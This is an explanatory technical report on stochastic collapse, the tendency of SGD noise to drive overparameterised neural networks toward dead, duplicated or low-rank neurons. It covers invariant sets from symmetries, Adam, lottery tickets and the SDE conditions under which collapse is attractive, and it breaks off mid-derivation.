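# How stochastic gradient descent drives large neural networks toward smaller subnetworks, and what this does to generalisation

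## Large networks, stochastic gradient descent and what a subnetwork is

Stochastic collapse can happen when a neural network is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps, each computed from a small random sample of the training examples. The randomness in those steps can push a network with far more neurons than it needs into a state where many neurons have weights of almost zero or are nearly identical to one another. The network still takes up its full size on disk, but a much smaller one could compute the same outputs.

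Chen, Kunin and colleagues at Stanford University named the effect in *Stochastic Collapse*, a paper they presented in 2023 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

Their evidence included VGG-16, an image classifier that they trained for 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Large blocks of its neurons ended up with nearly identical weights. Ganguli (2023), one of the paper's authors, pointed out in the summer-school lecture *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)* that the blocks appear only after the network widens from 256 to 512 channels per layer (a channel is the counterpart of a neuron in this type of network). Much of the extra width was therefore redundant. These runs also used weight decay, an explicit penalty that shrinks every weight a little at each step and can also reduce a network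 to a smaller one, so the VGG-16 result alone can't show how much of the network's shrinking came from randomness.

In a smaller experiment in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons (4,000 parameters) on nine data points. After two million steps of SGD, again with weight decay, the neurons that had not shrunk to nearly zero fell into a few groups by direction, and directions within each group differed by at most about 0.045 degrees. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar also proved that, in the limit of infinitely many neurons, the number of directions can't exceed a cap that depends only on the training inputs. For nine points in a plane, no three of them on a line, the cap is 73.

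### The memorisation puzzle

Interest in the effect comes mostly from the older question of why large neural networks often generalise, meaning that they do well on new data. A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Textbook statistics gives reason to worry about such models, because a model that flexible can fit chance patterns in its training sample and then do badly on new data.

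In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a version of the Inception image classifier, with 1,649,402 parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. It labelled every training image correctly, and 85.75% of new images. They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again with the same settings. It again matched every training label, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it scored 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes gives. A larger Inception network, trained on about a million images with random labels from 1,000 categories, still reached 95.20% accuracy on its training set.

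Both CIFAR-10 runs used the same architecture, parameter count and training settings, so none of these alone can explain why one network generalised and the other did not. Parameter count also does not explain why Inception generalised better than a plain network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. The plain network had 1,735,178 parameters, about as many as Inception, and also fitted the true labels perfectly, but it scored only 52.39% on new images.

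Explicit regularisation, meaning measures added to training to discourage overfitting, is not the answer either. Inception scored 89.05% with weight decay and random cropping of the images, and 85.75% with neither. That is a useful gain, but the unregularised network was already far above 10%. Inception could also still memorise random labels with weight decay on.

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained sets of 20 convolutional networks that were identical except for their random starting weights. When trained on true labels, the networks in a set made similar predictions on unseen images. When trained on one fixed set of random labels, they agreed almost perfectly on the training images but diverged on unseen ones, each growing more confident in its own predictions. Many different functions can therefore fit the training data, but when the labels carry real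 structure, something leads training to roughly the same one from any starting weights.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that SGD itself does part of the selecting among solutions, and they pointed to linear models, where SGD ends at a solution with small weights. This is called implicit bias, a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training procedure and not from the stated objective. Stochastic collapse is a proposed implicit bias of SGD. If training drives a network with 1.6 million parameters into a state that a far smaller network could reproduce, its parameter count overstates how flexible the trained network is. This would at least partly explain why large networks can do well on new data, though Liang and colleagues note that a cap on the number of distinct neurons is often too weak to guarantee good results. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics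 in Optimization*, take the basic effect as known and study how neurons merge over time.

### Neurons, losses and noisy steps

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers, and a layer is a set of neurons that work side by side. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products together, adds one more number called the bias (no relation to implicit bias), and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result goes to every neuron in the next layer, and each of those multiplies it by a weight of its own. So a neuron has *incoming* weights, one for each input, and *outgoing* weights, one for each neuron that it feeds. Neurons between the input and the output are hidden neurons. With one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, the whole network is

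$$f(x) = a_0 + \sum_{p=1}^{m} a_p\,\sigma(w_p \cdot x + w_{p0}),$$

where $w_p$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $p$, $w_{p0}$ is its bias, $a_p$ holds its outgoing weights, and $a_0$ holds the biases of the output neurons.

Write θ for all the parameters together. The loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ measures how wrong the network is on training example $i$, and the training loss $L(\theta)$ is the average over all $n$ examples. Its gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the other way. Full-batch gradient descent does this literally, with the gradient over all the data at every step. That is expensive, and SGD draws a random batch $B$ of $b$ examples instead:

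$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

The learning rate η sets the step length, and $b$ is the batch size. Attri and Guth used batches of 128, so one pass through CIFAR-10 took about 390 steps.

The gradient on a batch differs a little from the gradient on all the data, and this difference is called gradient noise. It averages to zero over the possible batches. Averaging over $b$ independent examples cuts its variance by a factor of $b$ (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Learning the identity*). Each step at learning rate η adds noise of variance proportional to η²/b to the parameters, and the number of steps in a fixed amount of training time (steps multiplied by η) is proportional to 1/η. The accumulated variance therefore grows like η/b, so large learning rates and small batches both make training noisier. Theorists often replace gradient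 noise with label noise, which is easier to handle and consists of fresh random errors of variance ζ² added to the training labels at each step.

Gradient flow is the limit of full-batch gradient descent as the learning rate η goes to zero, and it has no randomness. It is a good baseline because any difference between it and SGD must come from SGD's finite steps or its noise. Arditi and colleagues give an example of a network with two weights, $f(x) = vux$, which is trained to return its input $x$ from labels that equal $x$ plus random error. Any pair with $uv = 1$ is a perfect solution, so the best solutions form a curve of constant loss. Gradient flow stops at the point where it reaches this curve. SGD, with η = 0.01 and one example per step, also reaches the curve quickly, but then drifts along it until it settles near $u = v = 1$ or $u = v = -1$.

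The drift comes from the gradient noise, since the loss is the same everywhere on the curve. The variance of the noise there is $4(u^2 + 1/u^2)$, which equals 17 at $u = 2$ and falls to its minimum of 8 at $u = \pm 1$. SGD drifts to where this variance is smallest. Both weights stay well away from zero, so nothing collapses in this example, but it shows that noise can determine which of several solutions with equal loss SGD reaches.

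### Three ways for a network to be smaller than it looks

A network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and 10 outputs has 5,560 parameters. Each hidden neuron has 100 incoming weights, one bias and 10 outgoing weights, so the 50 hidden neurons account for 50 × 111 = 5,550 parameters. The other 10 are the biases of the output neurons.

Suppose that all the weights into and out of ten of the hidden neurons are zero, and so are their biases. These neurons contribute nothing to any output, so deleting them leaves a network that computes exactly the same function with 40 hidden neurons and 4,450 parameters, 1,110 fewer than before.

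Or suppose that all fifty neurons are active, but ten of them are duplicates of others in the layer. Two neurons $p$ and $q$ with the same incoming weights and the same bias always produce the same output $h$, so the next layer receives $a_p h + a_q h = (a_p + a_q)h$. One neuron with the summed outgoing weights can replace both. Merging the ten duplicates saves the same 1,110 parameters. With ReLU, two neurons can also be merged if their incoming weights and biases differ only by a positive factor, because that factor only scales the output. Whether they can be merged this way depends on the direction of their incoming weights and bias, which is why Liang and colleagues counted directions. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) covers the same grouping of neurons under the name "condensation".

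A network can also be small without any dead or duplicated neurons. The hidden layer's incoming weights form a matrix with 50 rows, one for each neuron, and 100 columns, one for each input. If every row is a mixture of the same five rows, the matrix has rank 5, meaning that only five of its singular values are nonzero. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. A matrix is low rank when its rank is small compared with its size. The 50 neurons may all behave differently, but they respond to only five combinations of the 100 inputs. The layer's weights can then be written as a 50 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 100 matrix, which takes 750 numbers instead of 5,000 and reduces the whole network to 1,310 parameters.

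The categories overlap, since a zero row or a repeated row also lowers the highest rank a matrix can have. Chen and colleagues call the network with duplicated neurons a "low-rank subnetwork" and the one with zeroed neurons a "sparse" one. Here, "subnetwork" means the smaller network that remains when some neurons are zero, identical to others, or confined to a few independent directions. The independent neurons of a layer are the ones that are neither near zero nor near copies of another, so the first and second examples both have 40 out of 50. Weights in a trained network seldom match exactly, so any count of independent neurons depends on how close counts as the same.

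### How this differs from lottery tickets

The idea of a small network inside a large one is probably most familiar from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is a different claim from the one in this report. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a large network with random starting weights already contains a much smaller network that could be trained alone to the same accuracy in no more steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. To find one, they trained the large network, removed the weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and trained again, usually repeating this over several rounds.

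On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a winning ticket with 21% of the original weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. This result depended on the weights' starting values. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random starting values, the network took 2.51 times as long as the winning ticket and was half a percentage point less accurate.

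A winning ticket exists before training starts, and an experimenter finds it by pruning, whereas stochastic collapse happens during training, without pruning. Collapse also acts on whole neurons, zeroing or merging them, while Frankle and Carbin pruned individual connections, so a neuron could survive with only some of its inputs.

Resetting the remaining weights to their initial values failed in harder settings, as *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) recounts, so researchers began resetting them to their values from early in training. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) reports that VGG11, an image classifier, with 80% of its weights removed, reached 89.94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after a reset to the initial weights and 91.22% after a reset to the weights from the fiftieth pass through the data.

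Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that SGD "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights", though they labelled this untested. This comes closest to stochastic collapse, but it concerns which weights are useful and doesn't cover what happens to the surplus neurons. Under stochastic collapse, those neurons go to zero or become copies of other neurons.

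## Why a dead or duplicated neuron stays that way

Chen and colleagues showed that once all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, or two neurons in a layer are identical, no later step of SGD can undo this, whatever examples the batches contain and however large the learning rate is.

A set $A$ of parameter values is an invariant set of SGD if training that starts in $A$ stays in $A$ at every later step, for every batch size, every learning rate η > 0 and every sequence of batches. The set of all parameter values is trivially invariant. So is any single point where the network fits every training example with zero loss, because every example's gradient is zero there. The useful invariant sets lie between these extremes and correspond to smaller networks.

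### One gradient step, neuron by neuron

In a network with one hidden layer, neuron $p$ computes the sum $z_p = w_p \cdot x + w_{p0}$ and passes on $h_p = \sigma(z_p)$. Let $g$ be the vector of derivatives of the loss on one example with respect to the network's outputs. The chain rule gives the gradients for everything attached to the neuron:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_p} = h_p\, g, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_p} = (a_p \cdot g)\,\sigma'(z_p)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_{p0}} = (a_p \cdot g)\,\sigma'(z_p).$$

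The same formulas hold in a deeper network, where $x$ stands for the previous layer's outputs and $g$ for the derivatives with respect to the sums that the next layer's neurons compute.

If the neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, then $z_p = 0$ and $h_p = \sigma(0)$. If σ(0) = 0, the gradient for the outgoing weights is zero. The gradients for the incoming weights and bias contain the factor $a_p$, so they are zero as well. This holds for each example and therefore for any batch, so the neuron's weights and bias never change.

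Most common activation functions, including ReLU, tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), pass through the origin. But the logistic sigmoid equals ½ at zero, so the outgoing weights get a gradient of $g/2$ and the neuron revives at the next step.

It matters that the weights on both sides are zero. A GELU neuron whose incoming weights and bias are zero but whose outgoing weights are not contributes nothing to the output. But $a_p \cdot g$ is generally not zero, so the incoming weights start to grow again. A neuron with zero outgoing weights and nonzero incoming ones also recovers, because it still produces a signal $h_p$.

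If neurons $p$ and $q$ are duplicates, with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, then $h_p = h_q$ and $a_p \cdot g = a_q \cdot g$. All their gradients are therefore equal, and SGD makes the same update to both. Unlike a dead neuron, they keep learning, but they remain identical. If every neuron in a layer starts with the same weights, the layer acts as a single neuron throughout training, which is why practitioners start from random weights.

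This condition is stricter than the one for merging two neurons, which does not restrict the outgoing weights. If $p$ and $q$ share their incoming weights and bias but $a_q = 3a_p$, the gradient for the incoming weights of $q$ is three times as large as for $p$, so the two neurons generally stop being identical at the next step.

Chen and colleagues counted these sets for a fully connected network with $m$ layers of weights and $k$ neurons in each of its $m-1$ hidden layers. There is one set for each neuron that could be zero, which gives $(m-1)k$, and one for each pair of neurons within a layer that could be equal, which gives $(m-1)k(k-1)/2$. With $m = 3$ and $k = 100$, that makes 200 sets of the first kind and 9,900 of the second. The sets overlap, and their intersections are also invariant, so if a network has thirty dead neurons and a cluster of twelve identical ones, SGD will preserve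 them all.

### Symmetry as the common cause

Both cases follow from a more general theorem. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their weights, doesn't change the network's output. Some activations, such as tanh, are odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z). With an odd activation, flipping the sign of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the output either, because the two minus signs cancel.

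Chen and colleagues proved that such symmetries create invariant sets. Write the change as a matrix $Q$ acting on the parameters θ, and suppose that $\ell_i(Q\theta) = \ell_i(\theta)$ for every example $i$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$Q^{\top}\nabla \ell_i(Q\theta) = \nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

If $Q\theta = \theta$, the equation becomes $Q^{\top}\nabla \ell_i(\theta) = \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$. When $Q$ is symmetric or orthogonal, this implies $Q\nabla \ell_i(\theta) = \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$. A gradient step from $\theta$ therefore ends at another point that $Q$ leaves unchanged, so the set of all such points is invariant under these steps.

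Swaps and sign flips are both reflections, and the points with $Q\theta = \theta$ form the mirror. The loss is the same at matching points on either side of the mirror, so on the mirror it can't slope toward either side.

The two-weight network $f(x) = vux$ from the previous section is a small example. Its loss depends only on the product $uv$, so swapping $u$ and $v$ doesn't change the loss, and the line $u = v$ is invariant. Flipping the signs of both weights doesn't change the loss either. This flip moves every point except the origin, where the single neuron is dead.

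A network with no activation function, $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$, has many more mirror symmetries. Any reflection $R$ of its hidden layer leaves the output unchanged, because $W_2 R R W_1 = W_2 W_1$. So for every unit direction $u$ in the hidden layer, the weights with $u^{\top}W_1 = 0$ and $W_2 u = 0$ form an invariant set. No signal passes along $u$, and training cannot change that. If $u$ points along one neuron, that neuron is dead. If $u$ points along the difference between two neurons, they are duplicates. For any other $u$, the network has lost one independent direction, though no neuron need be dead or duplicated. This low-rank case is as permanent in linear networks as the other two.

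GELU and ReLU are not odd functions, so flipping a neuron's signs slightly changes the output. The theorem still applies if the resulting change in the loss becomes negligible compared with the distance $d$ to the set as $d$ goes to zero. The flip changes the neuron's contribution by $a_p\,(\sigma(z_p) + \sigma(-z_p))$, where $a_p$ and $z_p$ both shrink at least in proportion to $d$. For GELU, the sum in brackets is about $0.8\,z_p^2$ near zero, so the change shrinks like $d^3$. For ReLU, the sum is $|z_p|$ and the change shrinks like $d^2$, which is still fast enough. For the sigmoid, the sum is always 1, so the change shrinks only like $d$ and the theorem does not apply, in agreement with the chain rule.

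With an odd activation, the symmetries also include a swap combined with a sign flip, so two neurons that are exact negatives of each other stay that way. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) describes the general pattern under these symmetries, in which one group of neurons is zero and the neurons within each other group are equal up to sign.

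Some invariant sets restrict where SGD can go without making the network smaller. Chen and colleagues gave the example of a softmax output, which turns class scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every class's score doesn't change the probabilities, so some sums of the weights just before the softmax keep their starting values throughout training.

### Residual connections and ReLU

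Many modern networks have residual connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, and these make the conditions stricter. Suppose that neuron $p$ in layer $l_2$ also receives the output of neuron $p$ in layer $l_1$, and that only the weights around the later neuron are zero. The earlier neuron's signal still passes through, so the later neuron's outgoing weights get a gradient proportional to that signal and move away from zero. Chen and colleagues therefore required the weights around the neuron to be zero at both layers. For duplicates, they required the two neurons' weights to match each other at both layers. If $l_1$ also has a residual input, the requirement extends to the layer that supplies it. A layer inside a residual block, off the skip path, needs only the ordinary condition, so dead and duplicated neurons should be easier to reach in some layers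 than in others. Chen and colleagues suspected that this explains an uneven pattern across the layers of ResNet-18, an image classifier with residual connections.

ReLU may have more invariant sets than GELU or tanh. Chen and colleagues left the question open and avoided it in their experiments by replacing ReLU with GELU. One family of extra sets follows from the chain rule. Suppose neuron $q$'s bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are $c$ times those of neuron $p$, where $c$ is positive. With ReLU, the output and gradients of $q$ are then also $c$ times those of $p$, so SGD preserves the ratio and the two neurons' weights keep pointing in the same direction. Exact duplicates are the case $c = 1$.

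ReLU neurons can also die with all their weights far from zero. ReLU is zero for negative inputs, so if $z_p$ is negative on every training example, both $h_p$ and $\sigma'(z_p)$ are zero, and so are the gradients of all the neuron's weights. A neuron in the first hidden layer can't leave this state because its inputs are the fixed training data. In a deeper layer, the inputs depend on earlier weights, and training those weights may reactivate the neuron.

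*Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) proves a version for whole layers. If every neuron in a hidden layer is inactive on every possible input, that layer and all the layers before it get zero gradient and never change under SGD, momentum methods or Adam. The network's output no longer depends on its input. Since random initial weights can produce this state, training has a positive probability of never reaching the lowest possible error, and for networks of limited width this probability approaches one as depth grows.

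How much this matters in practice depends on the width. If a ReLU layer follows another ReLU layer and all its weights and biases are negative, it is inactive, because its inputs are never negative. With two neurons per layer, each layer has six weights and biases, so under symmetric random initialisation it is inactive with probability at least 1/64. Over 300 layers, the chance that at least one is inactive exceeds 99%. With 100 neurons per layer, the lower bound for each layer falls to $2^{-10{,}100}$. The theorem still holds for wide networks, but the event it describes will not occur in them.

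A small change to the weights usually leaves an inactive ReLU neuron inactive, so inactive states occupy a region of parameter space with nonzero volume, unlike states where weights are exactly zero or exactly equal.

### Cloned neurons in larger architectures

Chen and colleagues proved their results on duplicates for feed-forward networks in which the duplicates have identical weights. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, found that neurons can stay duplicates even when their individual weights differ, as long as certain sums of those weights match. Suppose that neurons $r$ and $s$ are clones in one layer, $p$ and $q$ are clones in the next, and $p$ has weight 1 from $r$ and 3 from $s$, while $q$ has 3 from $r$ and 1 from $s$. Because $r$ and $s$ send the same signal, $p$ and $q$ each receive four times that signal. The weights leaving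 $r$ and $s$ also add up to four each, so $r$ and $s$ get matching error signals back. All four weights then get the same gradient and shift by the same amount, so the sums stay equal. Comparing individual weights can therefore miss cloned neurons.

The result also holds beyond plain feed-forward networks. Joudaki and colleagues proved that a whole network preserves clones if each of its parts turns cloned inputs into cloned outputs and does the same for the error signals passed backwards. They checked this for convolutional layers, normalisation layers, residual connections and transformers, where one can duplicate entire attention heads.

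They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the data, doubled its width by copying every unit, and trained the enlarged network for another 500 passes alongside the original. With plain SGD, the enlarged multilayer network only ever computed functions that the original could also have computed. Adam did not separate the copies either.

Two changes to training separated duplicated neurons. Dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, drives two copies apart because it treats them differently. The other change was adding independent random noise to the gradients. In the plain multilayer networks, a single step with noise at 1% of the gradient's size was enough to start separating them. Vision transformers also left the cloned state after a small disturbance, but they did not move far from it.

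The noise from SGD's random batches can't separate exact duplicate neurons, however strong it is. Both copies have the same gradient on every example, so the choice of batch changes their gradients identically. Independent noise added to each weight can separate them immediately.

Joudaki and colleagues named weight decay as a possible exception, since it could break some of these symmetries. Decay at different rates for different weights would do that. Standard weight decay multiplies every weight by the same factor, slightly below one, so zeros stay at zero, equal weights stay equal, and the sets that Chen and colleagues described are preserved.

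### What survives under Adam

Practitioners train most large models with Adam or a variant of it. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step. It therefore changes weights with small gradients about as much per step as weights with large gradients.

Adam's steps depend on averages of past gradients, so having the right weights at one moment is not enough to keep a neuron dead or duplicated. A neuron whose weights all reach zero while its average gradient is still nonzero will move at the next step, and two neurons that become equal with different averages will separate. If the averages also match, identical gradients produce identical steps and the copies stay together. Joudaki and colleagues made matching averages a condition of their result. A dead neuron stays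 dead if both of its averages are zero. Ramachandran and Sra gave sufficient conditions under which Adam and its variant AdamW keep weights trapped near an invariant set, which is a stronger property than staying in one exactly.

Adam does break some of the other symmetries, because it rescales each weight separately. For a gradient of (1, 0), Adam's first step is about (1, 0) times the learning rate. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (0.71, 0.71), but the step becomes about (1, 1) times the learning rate, which is longer than the original step. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that the only rotations and reflections Adam preserves for every sequence of gradients are those that shuffle coordinates and flip signs.

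Changing coordinates can have a large effect on Adam's result. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports an experiment that recovered a matrix from measurements, using the same starting point in different coordinates. A general rotation changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size. Shuffling coordinates and flipping signs changed Adam's result only by rounding error, and gradient descent gave the same answer in every case.

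Dead neurons stay dead and duplicated neurons stay identical under Adam too, because Adam applies the same rule to every parameter and so respects swaps and sign flips. It generally does not preserve the linear network's other mirror symmetries. It also does not preserve proportional ReLU pairs with $c \neq 1$. Their gradients differ by a factor of $c$, but Adam takes nearly equal steps for both, so the ratio is lost after one step.

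### Staying is not the same as arriving

Dead and duplicated neurons stay that way even without the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. The proofs work example by example, so they apply equally to full-batch gradient descent. The neurons also stay that way when the data changes, which is why they can hold back a network that has to learn new tasks later.

Invariance also gives no reason to expect that training will ever reach such a set. In the earlier network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, a dead neuron requires 111 parameters to be exactly zero, and a duplicated pair requires 111 pairs of parameters to be exactly equal. Starting weights drawn from a normal distribution meet either condition with probability zero.

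Even a network that starts close to an invariant set may move away from it. In the two-weight network, suppose that the target is $f(x) = x$, the inputs have unit variance and the loss is half the squared error. The origin is invariant, but under gradient flow from $u = v = 0.01$, both weights double about every 0.7 units of training time until they get near 1, where the network fits the target. Joudaki and colleagues likewise found that cloned states were often unstable when disturbed. SGD can end up at such a set only if the batch noise overcomes this outward push, which is sometimes possible because the noise fades as the weights approach the set.

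## How gradient noise pulls a single weight direction to zero

Suppose each training step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chance. The average factor is 1.05, so the weight's mean grows by 5% a step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps. But a typical run of 100 steps gets about fifty of each factor, and $1.5^{50} \times 0.6^{50} = 0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$, so the median weight shrinks to about half a percent of its starting value.

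The mean grows because a few runs draw unusually many large factors. A weight needs at least 56 large factors in 100 steps to end above its starting value, which happens in about 14% of runs. After 1,000 steps, only about one run in 7,000 is above its starting value, but the mean has grown by a factor of more than $10^{21}$.

Taking logarithms turns the product of factors in a single run into a sum. The average logarithm of the factor is $\tfrac12(\log 1.5 + \log 0.6) \approx -0.053$. Over a long run, the logarithm of the weight therefore falls by about 0.053 per step, so the weight goes to zero with probability one.

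SGD behaves like this near an invariant set. On the set, no example's gradient pushes the parameters off it, so close to the set the outward or inward push from a batch is roughly proportional to the distance θ. Call this push $h\theta$, where $h$ is the curvature of the batch's loss. An SGD step is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta h \theta = (1 - \eta h)\,\theta.$$

With η = 0.1, the factors 1.5 and 0.6 come from batches with curvatures −5 and 4. The average curvature is −0.5, so the training loss has a local maximum at zero. Under full-batch gradient descent, the weight's distance from zero grows by 5% a step, while SGD with the same learning rate ends up at the maximum.

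### Convergence to a local maximum

Ziyin, Li and colleagues proved this directly from the discrete updates in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021), two years before Chen and colleagues named stochastic collapse. For the loss $\tfrac12 x w^2$, where $w$ is the weight and $x$ is a random number redrawn at every step, they showed that $w$ converges to zero if the average of $\log|1 - \eta x|$ is negative, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

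In their warm-up example, $x$ is 1 or $a - 1$ with equal probability, where $a$ is negative, and the learning rate η is 1. Each step is then equally likely to set the weight to exactly zero or multiply it by $2 - a$. After $t$ steps the weight is nonzero with probability at most $2^{-t}$, whatever its starting value, yet its mean grows by a factor of $1 - a/2$ at every step.

With $a = -1$, SGD escapes from the maximum if the learning rate η is below 0.5, converges to it if η is between 0.5 and about 1.28, and escapes again above that because the steps overshoot zero by too much. Ziyin and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations at η = 0.8, and the weights concentrated at the maximum. Adding a term $w^4/4$ gives the loss two minima, at about ±0.71. The weights still went to the maximum, and no run settled in a minimum, although many had started close to ±0.71.

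Even where SGD escapes, it may take a very long time. For $a = -0.1$, among learning rates up to 1, a typical weight grows fastest at about 0.045. Even at that rate it grows by only 0.11% a step, so it needs about 2,000 steps to grow tenfold. Full-batch gradient descent with η = 1 needs fewer than 50.

The same loss can also trap adaptive methods. Ziyin and colleagues ran Adam and AMSGrad (a variant with stronger convergence guarantees on some problems) with $a = -0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.2. Without momentum, both went to the maximum. With momentum, AMSGrad still did, but Adam reached neither the maximum nor the minimum.

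The example from Ziyin and colleagues that is closest to a neural network has one hidden neuron with a squaring activation, $f(x) = w_2(w_1x)^2$, and a single input, $x = 1$, whose label is −1 or 2 with equal chance. The best constant prediction is 0.5, which a curve of weights gives, with an average loss of 2.25. The dead neuron, $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, has a loss of 2.5 and is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. Training found the minimum at a learning rate of 0.001, but at 0.1 all 1,000 runs converged to the dead neuron. Training diverged at about 0.11, so in this case the collapse occurred close to the edge of instability. They called their constructions simplistic and left open whether practical networks collapse in the same way.

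Earlier proofs that SGD escapes saddle points assume that gradient noise persists at the saddle. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such saddles from those where the noise vanishes, such as the ones created by a network's symmetries. In a small ReLU network, SGD escaped the first kind immediately but stayed near the second kind for some time before escaping.

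The 2023 paper also sharpened the condition for the linear update above, showing that the weight converges to zero if and only if $\log|1 - \eta h|$ is negative on average, whatever the distribution of $h$. It proves that, for almost every starting point near a saddle, the average distance from the saddle does not shrink, and neither does any higher moment of that distance. Anyone who tracks only these averages will therefore always conclude that SGD escapes.

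### The condition in continuous time

Discrete updates are awkward to analyse once the loss is more complicated than a parabola, so most of the theory replaces them with a stochastic differential equation. For one direction, this is

$$d\theta = \mu\,\theta\,dt + c\,\theta\,dB.$$

Here $t$ is training time, and $B$ is Brownian motion, a random path whose change over a short time $dt$ has mean zero and variance $dt$. The drift rate μ is how fast the weight would grow without noise, and $c$ is the noise strength. Both terms contain θ, so both shrink as the weight approaches zero.

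For a small change in θ, the change in its logarithm is $d\theta/\theta - \tfrac12(d\theta/\theta)^2$ plus smaller terms. In ordinary calculus the squared term is negligible. Here it isn't, because the square of $c\,dB$ averages $c^2\,dt$, which is as large as the drift. Keeping it gives Itô's formula for the logarithm:

$$d\log\theta = \left(\mu - \frac{c^2}{2}\right)dt + c\,dB.$$

The extra $-c^2/2$ appears because fluctuations that cancel on average still shrink the weight. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves the weight at 99% of its original value.

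The median weight is therefore $\theta_0\,e^{(\mu - c^2/2)t}$, where $\theta_0$ is the starting value, and the mean is $\theta_0\,e^{\mu t}$. Zero attracts the weight when μ is below $c^2/2$. If μ is also positive, the mean grows even though almost every path goes to zero.

A path that converges to zero can still move far away from it first. The probability that it ever climbs from $\theta_0$ to a higher level $K$ is $(\theta_0/K)^{1 - 2\mu/c^2}$. If $c^2 = 4\mu$, a weight that starts at a hundredth of $K$ reaches $K$ with probability 10%, and one that starts at a ten-thousandth does so with probability 1%. This is the sense in which an invariant set is attractive. For any distance and any probability below 1, training that starts close enough to the set will stay within that distance forever with at least that probability.

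Chen and colleagues extended the condition to a general smooth loss. Their equation for SGD in one dimension is

$$d\theta = -L'(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{2D(\theta)}\,dB,$$

where $D(\theta)$, the diffusion, is $\eta/2b$ times the variance of the gradient across single examples. Suppose that θ = 0 is an invariant set. Then $L'(0) = 0$ and $D(0) = 0$, and since $D$ is never negative, its slope at zero must vanish too. Close to zero, the drift is therefore about $-L''(0)\,\theta$ and $2D$ is about $D''(0)\,\theta^2$. This is the earlier equation with $\mu = -L''(0)$ and $c^2 = D''(0)$. Their Theorem 4.1 follows: provided that $D''(0)$ is positive, zero is attractive if

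$$L''(0) + \tfrac12 D''(0) > 0$$

and is not attractive if the sum is negative. If the sum is exactly zero, higher derivatives decide.

The theorem allows $L''(0)$ to be negative, so SGD can settle at a saddle or a local maximum of the training loss, as Ziyin and colleagues had found. Since $D$ is proportional to η/b, so is the curvature of the steepest maximum at which the weight can stay at zero. Weight decay adds λ to $L''(0)$, which makes the condition easier to meet. In the opening example, $L''(0)$ is −0.5 and the curvature has a variance of 20.25 across batches. At η = 0.1, half of $D''(0)$ is about 1.01, roughly twice the 0.5 needed to offset $L''(0)$.

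### A loss with two minima and a maximum between them

Chen and colleagues illustrated the theorem with the loss $L(\theta) = \tfrac14(\theta^2 - \mu)^2$. It has minima at $\pm\sqrt{\mu}$ and a local maximum at zero, where the curvature is −μ. With multiplicative noise the dynamics are

$$d\theta = (\mu\theta - \theta^3)\,dt + c\,\theta\,dB.$$

They set μ = 1.5, which puts the minima at about ±1.22 and the predicted threshold at $c = \sqrt{2\mu} = \sqrt3 \approx 1.73$.

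This example has an exact solution for the distribution that the weight settles into. Paths cannot cross zero, so it is enough to find the density $p(\theta)$ for positive θ. In a steady state, the probability that the drift carries past any point must balance the probability that the noise carries back, which requires

$$(\mu\theta - \theta^3)\,p = \frac12\,\frac{d}{d\theta}\!\left(c^2\theta^2 p\right).$$

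Write $q = c^2\theta^2 p$. Dividing both sides by $q$ gives $q'/q = 2\mu/(c^2\theta) - 2\theta/c^2$, which integrates to $q \propto \theta^{2\mu/c^2}e^{-\theta^2/c^2}$. Hence

$$p(\theta) \propto \theta^{\,2\mu/c^2 - 2}\; e^{-\theta^2/c^2}.$$

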